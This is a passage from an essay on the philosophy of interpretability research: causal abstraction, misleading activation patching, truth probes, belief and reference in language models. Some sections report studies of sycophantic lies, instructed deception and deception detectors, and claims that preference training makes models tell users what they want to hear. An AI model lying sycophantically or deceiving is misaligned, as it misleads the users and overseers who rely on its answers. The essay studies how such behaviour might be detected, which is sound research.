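The theorem uses the same kind of swap as the equality example, in which every inserted state comes from running the network on some input. Roughly, it holds because an activation still identifies the input that produced it, so a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. It can take the parts of the activations that a swap combines, find the output the algorithm would give, and produce an activation that leads to that output. Every swap then succeeds, whatever the network normally does with its activations.

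Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps in practice. They trained small networks with three layers of 16 units on an equality task like the one above, with a list of four numbers in place of each single number. With linear maps, which here amount to rotations, interchange accuracy was much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones. With more powerful, nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network holds the two truth values. The most complex maps reached over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

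The tests on language models used four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. They also matched the algorithm, with lower accuracy, to fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

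An untrained language model has no method for working out who received the mango, so its perfect score must come mainly from what the map learned. These results also go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, so training may still fail to find one. For an algorithm that stores a copy of the first item, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million examples it never got above 55%, even on the examples it had trained on. The researchers suspect that the map was too small to learn such a complicated function.

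A further experiment partly answers the objection. In the main experiments on names, the test sentences were new but reused many names from training. When the team tested the maps on new names, the maps could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still matched perfectly, and linear ones did reasonably well. The test distinguished a model that can do the task from one that can't, but it covered only one task and one model size.

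Another response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, as we would hope. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a justification. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned some of the task themselves. The restriction could also make researchers miss a variable that the model encodes nonlinearly.

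The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps rest on an assumption about how networks encode information, while unrestricted maps make the test nearly uninformative. Researchers faced much the same choice with probes and never settled it.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem and compares it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. They objected that older accounts of what it takes for a physical system to run a program were so loose as to be trivial. The paper still leans toward saying that a network implements any algorithm that matches it under some map, because the map shows how, in principle, to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but it holds that not every such match explains much.

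On this view, a good explanation helps us predict what the system will do in cases we haven't examined. Suppose a child solves the equality task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we think she does it by judging each pair and comparing the judgements. If she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also solve it with pairs of arrows. If she fails, we should conclude that her internal state represents, at best, sameness within a narrower range. The paper cites Huang and colleagues, who located variables in language models using only linear maps and found that this helped predict the models' behaviour on altered versions of a task.

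The experiment with new names is a small test of this kind, and it supports the reply. But accepting the reply means conceding that high interchange accuracy alone doesn't justify a claim about what a network represents. Researchers also have to show that the match holds for inputs that weren't used to find it.

### Routes the model does not normally use

Linear methods can also mislead, even when researchers patch along a single direction. Makelov and colleagues show how this happens with two directions. The activation along the first differs between the two inputs, but later layers ignore it. The activation along the second is the same for both inputs, but changing it would change the output. Patching along a direction halfway between them can change the output because the difference along the first direction alters the activation along the second.

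Suppose one component's activation is [4, 0] for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and [0, 0] for "The Colosseum is in". The later layers ignore the first number. The second number would push them towards "Paris" if it rose above 1, but it never rises that high on ordinary inputs, because the model retrieves the city through some other component.

Now we patch along the diagonal direction [1, 1]. The part of the Eiffel Tower's [4, 0] along the diagonal is [2, 2], and the part of the Colosseum's [0, 0] is [0, 0]. Replacing the Colosseum's part with the Eiffel Tower's gives [2, 2]. The second number is now above 1, so the model outputs "Paris". The patch has only activated a pathway that was inactive for both inputs, so the result doesn't show that we have found where the model stores the landmark's city.

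In this example, patching the whole activation exposes the illusion. The activation becomes [4, 0], with the second number still 0, and the model continues to output "Rome".

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a real model, using a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. Distributed alignment search produced a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names, but it was in a layer that, according to an earlier analysis, contributes very little to the task. The method succeeded elsewhere in the model, where they found a direction for the same information and confirmed its role with further experiments on how the model does the task. They had a detailed earlier account of that computation to guide them, which researchers often lack.

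The illusion may also explain why researchers can sometimes change what a model says about a landmark by editing weights that don't appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of this kind, so the edit might work by activating a dormant pathway.

Wu and colleagues replied that patching along a direction that later layers only partly use is not inherently wrong. An earlier layer may write information along a diagonal direction while the next layer reads only part of it. If the Eiffel Tower's activation were [4, 4] instead of [4, 0], the two inputs would differ along the diagonal, even though the later layers did not use the first number. Makelov and colleagues agree that such a direction need not be an illusion, but they think it implausible that so many layers contain genuine ones.

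*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem doesn't depend on directions that the model ignores or never activates. The test case is a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A language model has information about the subject's gender and a direction that controls whether the verb is plural. An alignment map can connect the two, so that swapping the gender changes the verb. The team trained such a map on Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. The swaps had a strong effect, although the model doesn't follow the rule.

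The false match is harmless because nobody would propose that rule as an explanation of a real model. Addition is more worrying because we might expect a model to carry a one. Given 27 + 64, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answers 91. If researchers replace its state for "carry a one" with the state from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should drop to 81. Researchers couldn't find a state that behaves this way using rotations alone, but they could with the slightly more flexible map.

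Sutter and colleagues then examined the two coordinates that the map had adjusted. One direction separated problems with a carry from those without, but moving an activation along it didn't change the answer. Moving the activation at right angles to that direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. The map had combined the direction that tracked carrying with the one that changed the answer. Using the same information about carrying, they could also train maps that changed the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do.

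For comparison, they trained a map on the real rule that plural subjects take plural verbs. The activations for plural subjects were already in the region where the model produces plural verbs, so the map did not have to connect the two.

They also ablated the two coordinates in the addition case. Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%, so the model hardly needed the state that seemed to control its carrying. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that backup components might have hidden a larger effect. Still, the experiments give strong reason to doubt that Llama normally uses this state to carry ones, though it may well use another.

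### Claims and the evidence for them

Joshi and colleagues think that many disputes of this kind arise because researchers use evidence for one kind of causal claim to support another. They borrow a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates observed associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

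| Kind of evidence | Question about refusal | What an answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Can a probe predict refusal from this layer? | Refusal is decodable there | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does changing this layer change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the conditions tested | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether it works against new attacks |
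| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. What change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked in this case | Whether it would work for other prompts |

Probing provides evidence of association, while ablation, patching and steering provide evidence about the effects of interventions. Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims as very hard to verify. Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, but this only shows the effect of that change. They need an account of how the rest of the network would respond, and of what they are holding fixed, to claim that a component was necessary or to say what an untested change would have done.

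Evidence of the right kind may still fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In the Pythia experiments, the trained and untrained models both matched the algorithm perfectly on familiar names under a nonlinear map, but the two differed on new names.

Some researchers would rather avoid these questions and judge interpretability methods by whether they help with useful tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task gives reason to expect success on others only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work on the first task but fail on the others.

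In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind each. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Those claims may still be true, and the researchers who made them may not have meant the stronger reading. Few papers specify exactly what causal quantity they are estimating, so Joshi and colleagues assigned common verbs to levels of the hierarchy. They classed "encodes" as counterfactual, although some researchers use it only for what a probe can decode.

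## Whether an internal state can be wrong

In the strong sense of "represents", a state represents something only if it could be wrong. Neither decoding nor intervention by itself shows whether a state meets this requirement. If a model's states can't be wrong, we can't explain any of its failures by saying that it mistook one thing for another.

An image classifier has an obvious task to fail at, but a language model learns to predict text, and a lot of text is false. Suppose a model is continuing a pamphlet that begins "Scientists have lied to us for centuries. The earth is", and it gives "flat" a probability of 90% and "round" a probability of 5%. The pamphlet does continue with "flat". The usual training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so the penalty here is about 0.1. A model with the two probabilities swapped would have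 received a penalty of 3.0, even though it gave the true word the higher probability.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between two writers named John and Steve, uses the example of a model that writes "the earth is flat" to argue that most interpretability research doesn't deal with misrepresentation. Steve wants an account on which a system can be wrong "by its own lights". By that standard the model seems to be doing its job, because the sentence is a good prediction even though it is false.

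We also have to distinguish the word "flat" from the internal states that produced it. The word makes the sentence false, but whether anything inside the model misrepresents the earth depends on what sets the standard for counting a state as wrong.

### Where a standard could come from

One answer is that an internal state can be wrong only through people's interpretation of it. Steve compares the model to Wikipedia, where a false article misrepresents the world only through its readers. On this view, a state we label "flat earth" is wrong only because we read it that way, much as Egan treats content as a gloss. This view is easy to apply to the pamphlet, but the error then explains very little. If the model later miscalculates a flight time, we can say it did so because it had the earth's shape wrong only if the state was wrong independently of our reading.

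John suggests that training could supply the standard instead. This applies teleosemantics to networks. If training has optimised an activation vector to be active exactly when horses are present, the vector represents horses, even if a cow at night sometimes activates it. Researchers would then have to study what training selected for, since from the finished network they can learn only what activates the vector. John doesn't commit to this account, but he thinks it shows the problem can be solved.

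Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a system's goal doesn't tell us how the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things as a by-product. A model might similarly keep a record of the earth's shape because it helps to predict atlases, flight times and physics textbooks. If they are right, predicting "flat" could involve a malfunction even though training selects for prediction. A state that indicates "flat" while the model processes the pamphlet is wrong if training preserved it as a record of the earth's shape, but correct if training preserved it because it tracks what the current writer thinks.

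The same state could acquire a second function. After learning to predict text, most chat models go through further training that rewards answers people rate highly. Herrmann and Levinstein say this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. A state that helped the model predict text by tracking the facts might then help it earn high ratings by tracking what the user believes.

A reader who commented on the dialogue proposed a standard for error that doesn't depend on history. Suppose someone sees a cow at night and their "horse" neurons fire. They are mistaken if they confidently expect to see a horse when they point a flashlight at it. If they expect a horse or a cow with equal probability, the neurons may simply mean "horse or cow at night". The reader objected to John's account because people can also be wrong about things that don't affect their survival, such as whether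 a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

A language model predicts text, so by the reader's standard a "flat" state would be wrong if it led the model to mispredict something like the log of a ship sailing round the world, but not if it affected only predictions of the pamphlet. The standard is awkward for a model trained entirely on the writings of flat-earthers. The model would predict those writings very well, so its "flat" state would never count as an error, even if it was false.

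### Error as a departure from an algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* looks for the standard in the algorithm that a network approximately follows. For example, the small network from the last section judges whether "*a* = *b*" and "*c* = *d*" have the same truth value. Suppose a fault keeps units 1 and 2 at zero whenever the first pair is 7, 8. Given 7, 8, 2, 3, the network answers "false", but the right answer is "true" because neither pair is equal. Zeros in those units normally mean that the first pair is equal, so it is natural to say that they misrepresent 7 and 8 as equal, and that this explains the wrong answer.

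But a different algorithm, which checks whether *a* equals *b* or the pair is (7, 8), fits the faulty network perfectly. According to this algorithm the units are correct, so the disjunction problem returns. The paper acknowledges that its own definition, strictly applied, favours the algorithm with the exception built in. We can call the zeros an error only if we prefer an algorithm that fits the network less well.

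The paper gives two possible reasons for doing so. The algorithm without the exception is simpler, and generally choosing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. Alternatively, a larger system that contains the network might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make the simpler algorithm an ideal towards which these corrections move the network. Neither reason comes from the network's behaviour on the inputs we have tested, so this standard also depends on either our interest in prediction or the system's capacity to learn.

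For the pamphlet, we can compare three algorithms:

- Recall the earth's shape and write it down.
- Work out what this writer thinks the earth's shape is and write that down.
- Recall the earth's shape, then change the answer if the writer would disagree.

The simplest algorithm would not produce "flat". That would make "flat" an error if the algorithm described the model well, but it doesn't, because the model reliably adapts to the writer. The algorithm that only works out the writer's opinion does produce "flat" for the pamphlet, so by its standard "flat" is not an error. The last algorithm also produces "flat", but it has a separate variable for the earth's actual shape. That variable could have the value "round" while the model writes "flat", or it could have the value "flat" and be wrong.

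The training standard gives the same result. Something in the model could be wrong about the earth only if the model has a state that tracks the facts, separate from any state that tracks what the writer will say. Researchers have used probes to look for such states.

### Probes for truth

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and reported high accuracy on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". None of their statements contained "not". Herrmann and Levinstein report that when they added negated versions, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences. A state that marks both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as false isn't a good candidate for tracking whether penguins can fly.

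Newer studies show that the result depends heavily on where in the model researchers look. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the work on three other small models. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the false statement higher scores 0.

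Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfectly accurate on new sentences of that kind from layer 4 onwards. But at layers 4 to 10, their accuracy was about 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", labelling the true ones false and the false ones true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types of sentence.

Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions, one along which true and false reverse positions when a sentence contains "not" and one along which they don't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the stable direction dominated. An influential 2024 study had examined only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional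 space. Poulis and colleagues think it measured the model halfway through its processing.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had already questioned the older finding, suggesting that failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that the probes in that study transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to general question sets.

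Probes still have trouble with harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested whether probes could judge statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations carry information about whether the longer statements are true, but not along the direction that works for the shorter ones. The harder statements in these tests are also longer, which may be part of the reason.

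The prompt also affects which direction a linear probe finds for truth. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city, the direction they found was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. If the model has a single internal state for truth, a linear probe finds it in a different place when the prompt asks whether a statement is correct than when the prompt contains only the statement.

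### Reworded statements

A probe that fails on reworded sentences may have learned the wrong pattern, or the model may not distinguish true from false in the new wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to isolate the second possibility by both training and testing their probes on reworded sentences. They added typos and stray punctuation, imitated Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated statements into French and Spanish. Across ten models and more than 2,000 probes, they found that true and false statements generally became harder to separate as the wording grew less like ordinary text.

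Negation was an exception. On simple statements, their nonlinear probe did about as well with negated sentences as with the originals. They conclude that the earlier failure came from the trained probe, not from what the model represents. This doesn't show that the model uses the same state for both kinds of sentence, since a newly trained probe can use different information.

Translation made the probe worse even though the translated sentences were no more surprising to the model. Probes also deteriorated about as quickly on questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form. Typos may just make a sentence hard to read, since a person who can't decipher "Prais is in Farnce" still knows where Paris is. That wouldn't explain the effect of translation, because a person who knew the language would have no trouble reading a clean translation. When Haller and colleagues asked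 the models directly whether each statement was true, the answers on simple statements deteriorated faster than the probes did, so the difficulty isn't confined to the probes.

### Several kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the broadest of the recent studies, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used statements whose truth depended on definitions, facts about the world, logic, a fictional setting or ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement, and probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. These probes generalized considerably better than the earlier probe, which could fail on statements containing the word "not".

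The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with scores of about 0.55. In the first test, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a made-up user had claimed expertise and endorsed an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a sycophantic lie. In the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and labelled true statements as lies because they went against the instructions. This second test resembles the pamphlet, because the context calls for falsehoods. The probes' score fits neither a state that tracked literal truth, which should have scored near 0 on those labels, nor one that tracked what the context called for, which should have scored near 1.

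Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on every kind of data, and it did well on all of it. They infer that general directions for truth exist alongside narrower ones, and that training on one kind of statement may fail to find the general ones. If so, a probe's failure to transfer does not prove that no general direction exists. But the probe's training data included examples of every kind of lie in the test, and they warn that it may miss new kinds.

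They then steered a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, along the directions they had found and measured how the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one changed on 1,024 factual questions. The narrow directions increased these odds by about 5% on average, and the general direction reduced them by about 7%. The effects are small and cover only one kind of question, but they suggest that the direction most useful for detecting truth may not be one that the model uses to produce true answers.

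### What would make a state belief-like

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** what we decode from the state is mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the decoded verdicts are roughly consistent, extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", and don't change when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning.
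- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way appropriate to a belief, to work out what to write.

Accuracy comes first because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Accuracy alone can't be enough, because researchers can test it only on settled facts, where "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and "true and believed by most Westerners". Coherence doesn't rule out these alternatives either, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent.

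Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use by imagining that we ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. We then push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was relying on that state. Real cases are harder because what a system does with a belief depends on its aims. A deceptive model would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one, but would write quite different answers.

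Of these four conditions, the newer probes do well on accuracy for simple facts. They are fairly coherent under negation and conjunction in the middle layers, but less so under rewording. On uniformity and use, Ying and colleagues found that the general direction is the most uniform but steers the model slightly the wrong way, while most of the narrow directions steer it the right way but don't work across subjects. No single direction in these studies clearly meets all four conditions.

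Herrmann and Levinstein leave out Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible, calling it redundant for their purposes. If a state represents whether claims are true, it can misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value. This is correct, but it assumes we already know that the state represents truth. Suppose the state marks a popular misconception as true. That is an error if the state represents truth, but not if it represents what most people believe. Their conditions can make one reading more plausible, particularly if the model acts on the misconception, but they don't settle whether the state is wrong.

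In the pamphlet example, a state that met the conditions would at least let us distinguish two cases. If the state marked "the earth is flat" as false while the model wrote "flat", the model would have the facts right and be imitating the writer. If the state marked the sentence as true, and the model used that state to answer questions about navigation, we would have good reason to say the model was wrong about the earth's shape.

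### Representing that something is true and believing it

Even a state that marks a sentence as true need not be a belief. Ying and colleagues' fictional set includes the true statement "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Someone who knows *The Lord of the Rings* can represent this as true in the story without believing that Frodo ever existed. Probes trained on fictional truths work well on facts about the world, so we can't tell from a positive reading alone whether the model represents a sentence as true in a story or true of the world.

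Theories of belief differ on what more belief requires. On representational views, believing something means having an internal structure that expresses it, such as a sentence in a language of thought, and that functions as a belief rather than as a supposition or part of a story. Herrmann and Levinstein take a similar approach. They look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true and that the model uses to determine what it writes, though they acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require one. They look inside the model because its internals are far easier to examine than a brain's, and because its behaviour provides less evidence than a person's does.

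On interpretational views, a system believes something to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt this view from Dennett in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They accept that an explicit internal representation might be enough for belief, but they don't think it is necessary. For example, a programmer might say that Gemini "thinks" she is using one software tool when she is using another, and fix the problem by correcting the prompt. Her attribution is useful even though she hasn't looked inside the model.

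Smith and colleagues explain why beliefs are harder to attribute to language models than to animals. We normally infer a belief from an action together with a desire. If a dog wants food and runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. Nobody is sure what desires, if any, a language model has. In a plain conversation, a model's only actions are statements, so we can't check what it says against what it does. Its apparent beliefs also change with the prompt.

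When researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept that identity and was very hard to dislodge from it. When they gave it various roles from an honesty test and then told it to stop roleplaying, it almost always identified itself as Gemini. They suggest that the Qwen prompt changed what the model believed about itself, while the other prompts only gave it a role. The same doubt applies to the sycophantic lies, since a model that adopts a mathematician's answer may be flattering her or may have reasonably changed its mind.

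To find out whether the model believes that the earth is flat, an interpreter would therefore look at much more than the pamphlet. If the model plans air routes and calculates sunset times as though the earth were round, and drops the flat-earth talk as soon as someone asks it to, then the interpreter can predict its behavior better by treating it as a believer in a round earth who is imitating a writer. This would be true even if no probe ever found an internal state for the earth's shape. Herrmann and Levinstein would see the probes' failure to find one as a reason not to call the model a believer, because they doubt that talking about its beliefs would help us much without a suitable internal state. Smith and colleagues could accept the same result and still attribute the belief as long as it predicted what the model did.

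## Whether a model's words and internal states refer

A model can be wrong about the earth's shape only if something it writes, or some state inside it, is about the earth. Either can be true without the other, though people who ask whether language models "mean" anything often don't distinguish them. For example, the words in a photocopied atlas refer to the earth although no state of the photocopier does, and a frog's visual signal is plausibly about food even though frogs have no words.

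### Training on form alone

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They call the observable side of language "form", which includes marks on paper, bytes and movements of the mouth. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker is trying to communicate. Suppose someone points at a tree and says "That's an elm". A listener who sees the tree can work out what the speaker intends to refer to, but a model gets only the words. Lederman and Mahowald summarise the argument in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024): a model has no perceptual contact with the things people talk about, so it can't learn their communicative intents and can't understand language.

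Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Bender and Koller's main argument is about whether a model can learn how words relate to the world. Whether the model's own words stand in that relation is a different question, so concluding that they don't refer takes a further step. Words can refer even when the person producing them doesn't understand them, as when a typesetter who can't read Greek sets a page about Athens.

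### The Peano example

Mandelkern and Linzen start with an example in which ants crawling through sand at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, also texts you that sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. The ants haven't said anything, though you can read their trail as if they had.

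Now suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made this mistake. His only substantive belief about Peano is then false of Peano and true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. We judge it false, so something else must determine who the name refers to. According to externalists such as Kripke and Putnam, Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke picked up the name from people who had picked it up from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano.

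Putnam argued that common nouns work in a similar way. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. Speakers can also rely on experts to settle what a word refers to, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech.

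Suppose a language model trains on the article Luke read and then writes the same false sentence. Like Luke, the model has no experience of Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that the shape of a word doesn't determine its referent, but they reply that the training text also has a history. The people who wrote it used "Peano" to refer to Peano, whether or not the model can detect this.

Whether a model's use of "Peano" refers to Peano then depends on whether the model belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen take models' ordinary conversation as some evidence that they belong to such a community, but don't claim to have settled the question. A critic might say that members must draw the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but these rely on connections between words, which a language model is best placed to learn.

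Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and gradually learns to converse through a text screen, his only contact with the world. Most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano, so isolation alone can't prevent reference. But Izzy is a person, and we readily assume that he intends to talk about the same person his correspondents do. The example doesn't show that a system without such intentions could refer.

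### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke thought that whoever receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, my use of it doesn't refer to the emperor, even though I got the name from people who were talking about him.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, build on this. They argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In one of their examples, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners may take her to be talking about the cricket bat, but what she said still seems false, so her intention must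 have settled which meaning "bat" had. On their view, if a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, there is no fact about which meaning its "bat" has. We read the sentence as if a competent speaker had produced it, and may learn something true that way. They call this ersatz meaning.

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate an objection of this kind. Because of Luke's case, they reject the idea that a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs. They find it more plausible that she must intend her word to refer to whatever its history in her community makes it refer to. But having this intention must require very little, because small children refer to things without being able to say anything sensible about reference or communities. They leave open whether a language model could have such an intention.

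Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that it couldn't. They agree that the intention can be implicit. In a person, it consists in having an internal concept that corresponds to the name and explains how she uses it. They give several reasons why a model can't have anything similar:

- Tokens often don't coincide with units of meaning, and the model gives "bat" the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport.
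- The same kind of network can train on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they encode language.
- Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens tend to occur together.

The point about "bat" holds only for the vector that the model looks up at the start, because each layer then mixes in information from the surrounding words. The physicist Joo Yull Rhee makes this point in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) with the example of "Paris", which a model processes differently in a question about capitals and in a sentence about Paris, Texas. Human neurons also lack labels showing whether they are processing speech or the smell of coffee. The argument from training is stronger, but it assumes that the goal of training determines what the model's states are about, which we have already seen reasons to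 doubt.

On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intentions, it seems researchers could test whether a model has them. They could look for one internal state that is active for animal bats and another for cricket bats, then swap the two and see whether the model's next sentence changes accordingly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably reply that any set of vectors is open to many interpretations. Their objection about the model's words would then depend on a claim about the content of its internal states.

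The aardvark example also doesn't fully support their argument. The aardvark's owner breaks the chain by deciding to use "Napoleon" for something new. That doesn't show that the chain needs a positive intention to continue when nobody has decided to break it.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and drop intentions. They propose that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if most of the training text with that name were about a famous boxer, the model would be referring to the boxer even when it told a customer called Muhammad his credit score. A defender could reply that the customer's own message is the source in this case, but would then have to explain how a conversation overrides the training data.

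### Language models as libraries

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, even though the photocopier intends nothing, because the machine preserves what Carson's words meant. So a process without intentions can produce words that refer. The remaining disagreement is whether a language model preserves enough meaning for its words to refer.

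The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view bibliotechnism. They distinguish basic reference, which only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce, from derivative reference, which depends on basic reference. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word has basic reference. The same word in a printed copy of her book has derivative reference, and so does the word in a photocopy of the page, even one made by accident. If language models are only a cultural technology, all their words refer derivatively or not at all.

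A model writes sentences nobody has written before, and their meaning is harder to explain because the model can't be copying them. Lederman and Mahowald consider two simpler machines. One picks single words at random from a body of text and copies them out. Each "Shakespeare" it copies refers to the poet, but they judge that if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string as a whole would have no meaning, because the word order would be a fluke. The other machine takes a sentence and replaces each name with a random one from its data. When it turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the original.

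Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model preserves intelligibility. A model trained on intelligible text mostly writes intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. Preserving grammar alone wouldn't make a model's output intelligible, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but nonsensical. On this view, the model's individual words inherit their meanings from the training text, and its sentences make sense because its output depends on whether that text was intelligible.

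Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language, English*, with the same syntax as English but a completely different interpretation. A model trained on English* text with the same statistics would have the same weights and outputs. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

A defender can answer that the English* text would still be intelligible to people who spoke English*. The example changes what the text means, but Lederman and Mahowald's test concerns what would happen if the text meant nothing. The example also resembles Twin Earth, where speakers in the same internal state refer to different liquids. An externalist expects the two models' outputs to differ in meaning too. A photocopier would produce identical pages from an English original and an English* one, and nobody would call the copies meaningless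 for that reason.

### A name nobody has used before

The library view has more trouble with names that a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet defending the third estate, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" before, so the name can't have inherited its referent from the training text.

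Lederman and Mahowald also imagine a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and describes the picture using those names. Here even the things named didn't exist until the model produced them. They assume that models can do this and ask what would follow. If the names refer derivatively, human intentions must come in somewhere else, and they consider four places:

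- **The people who rate answers during training.** But models without this training also seem to write meaningful text, and Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that they could coin names too.
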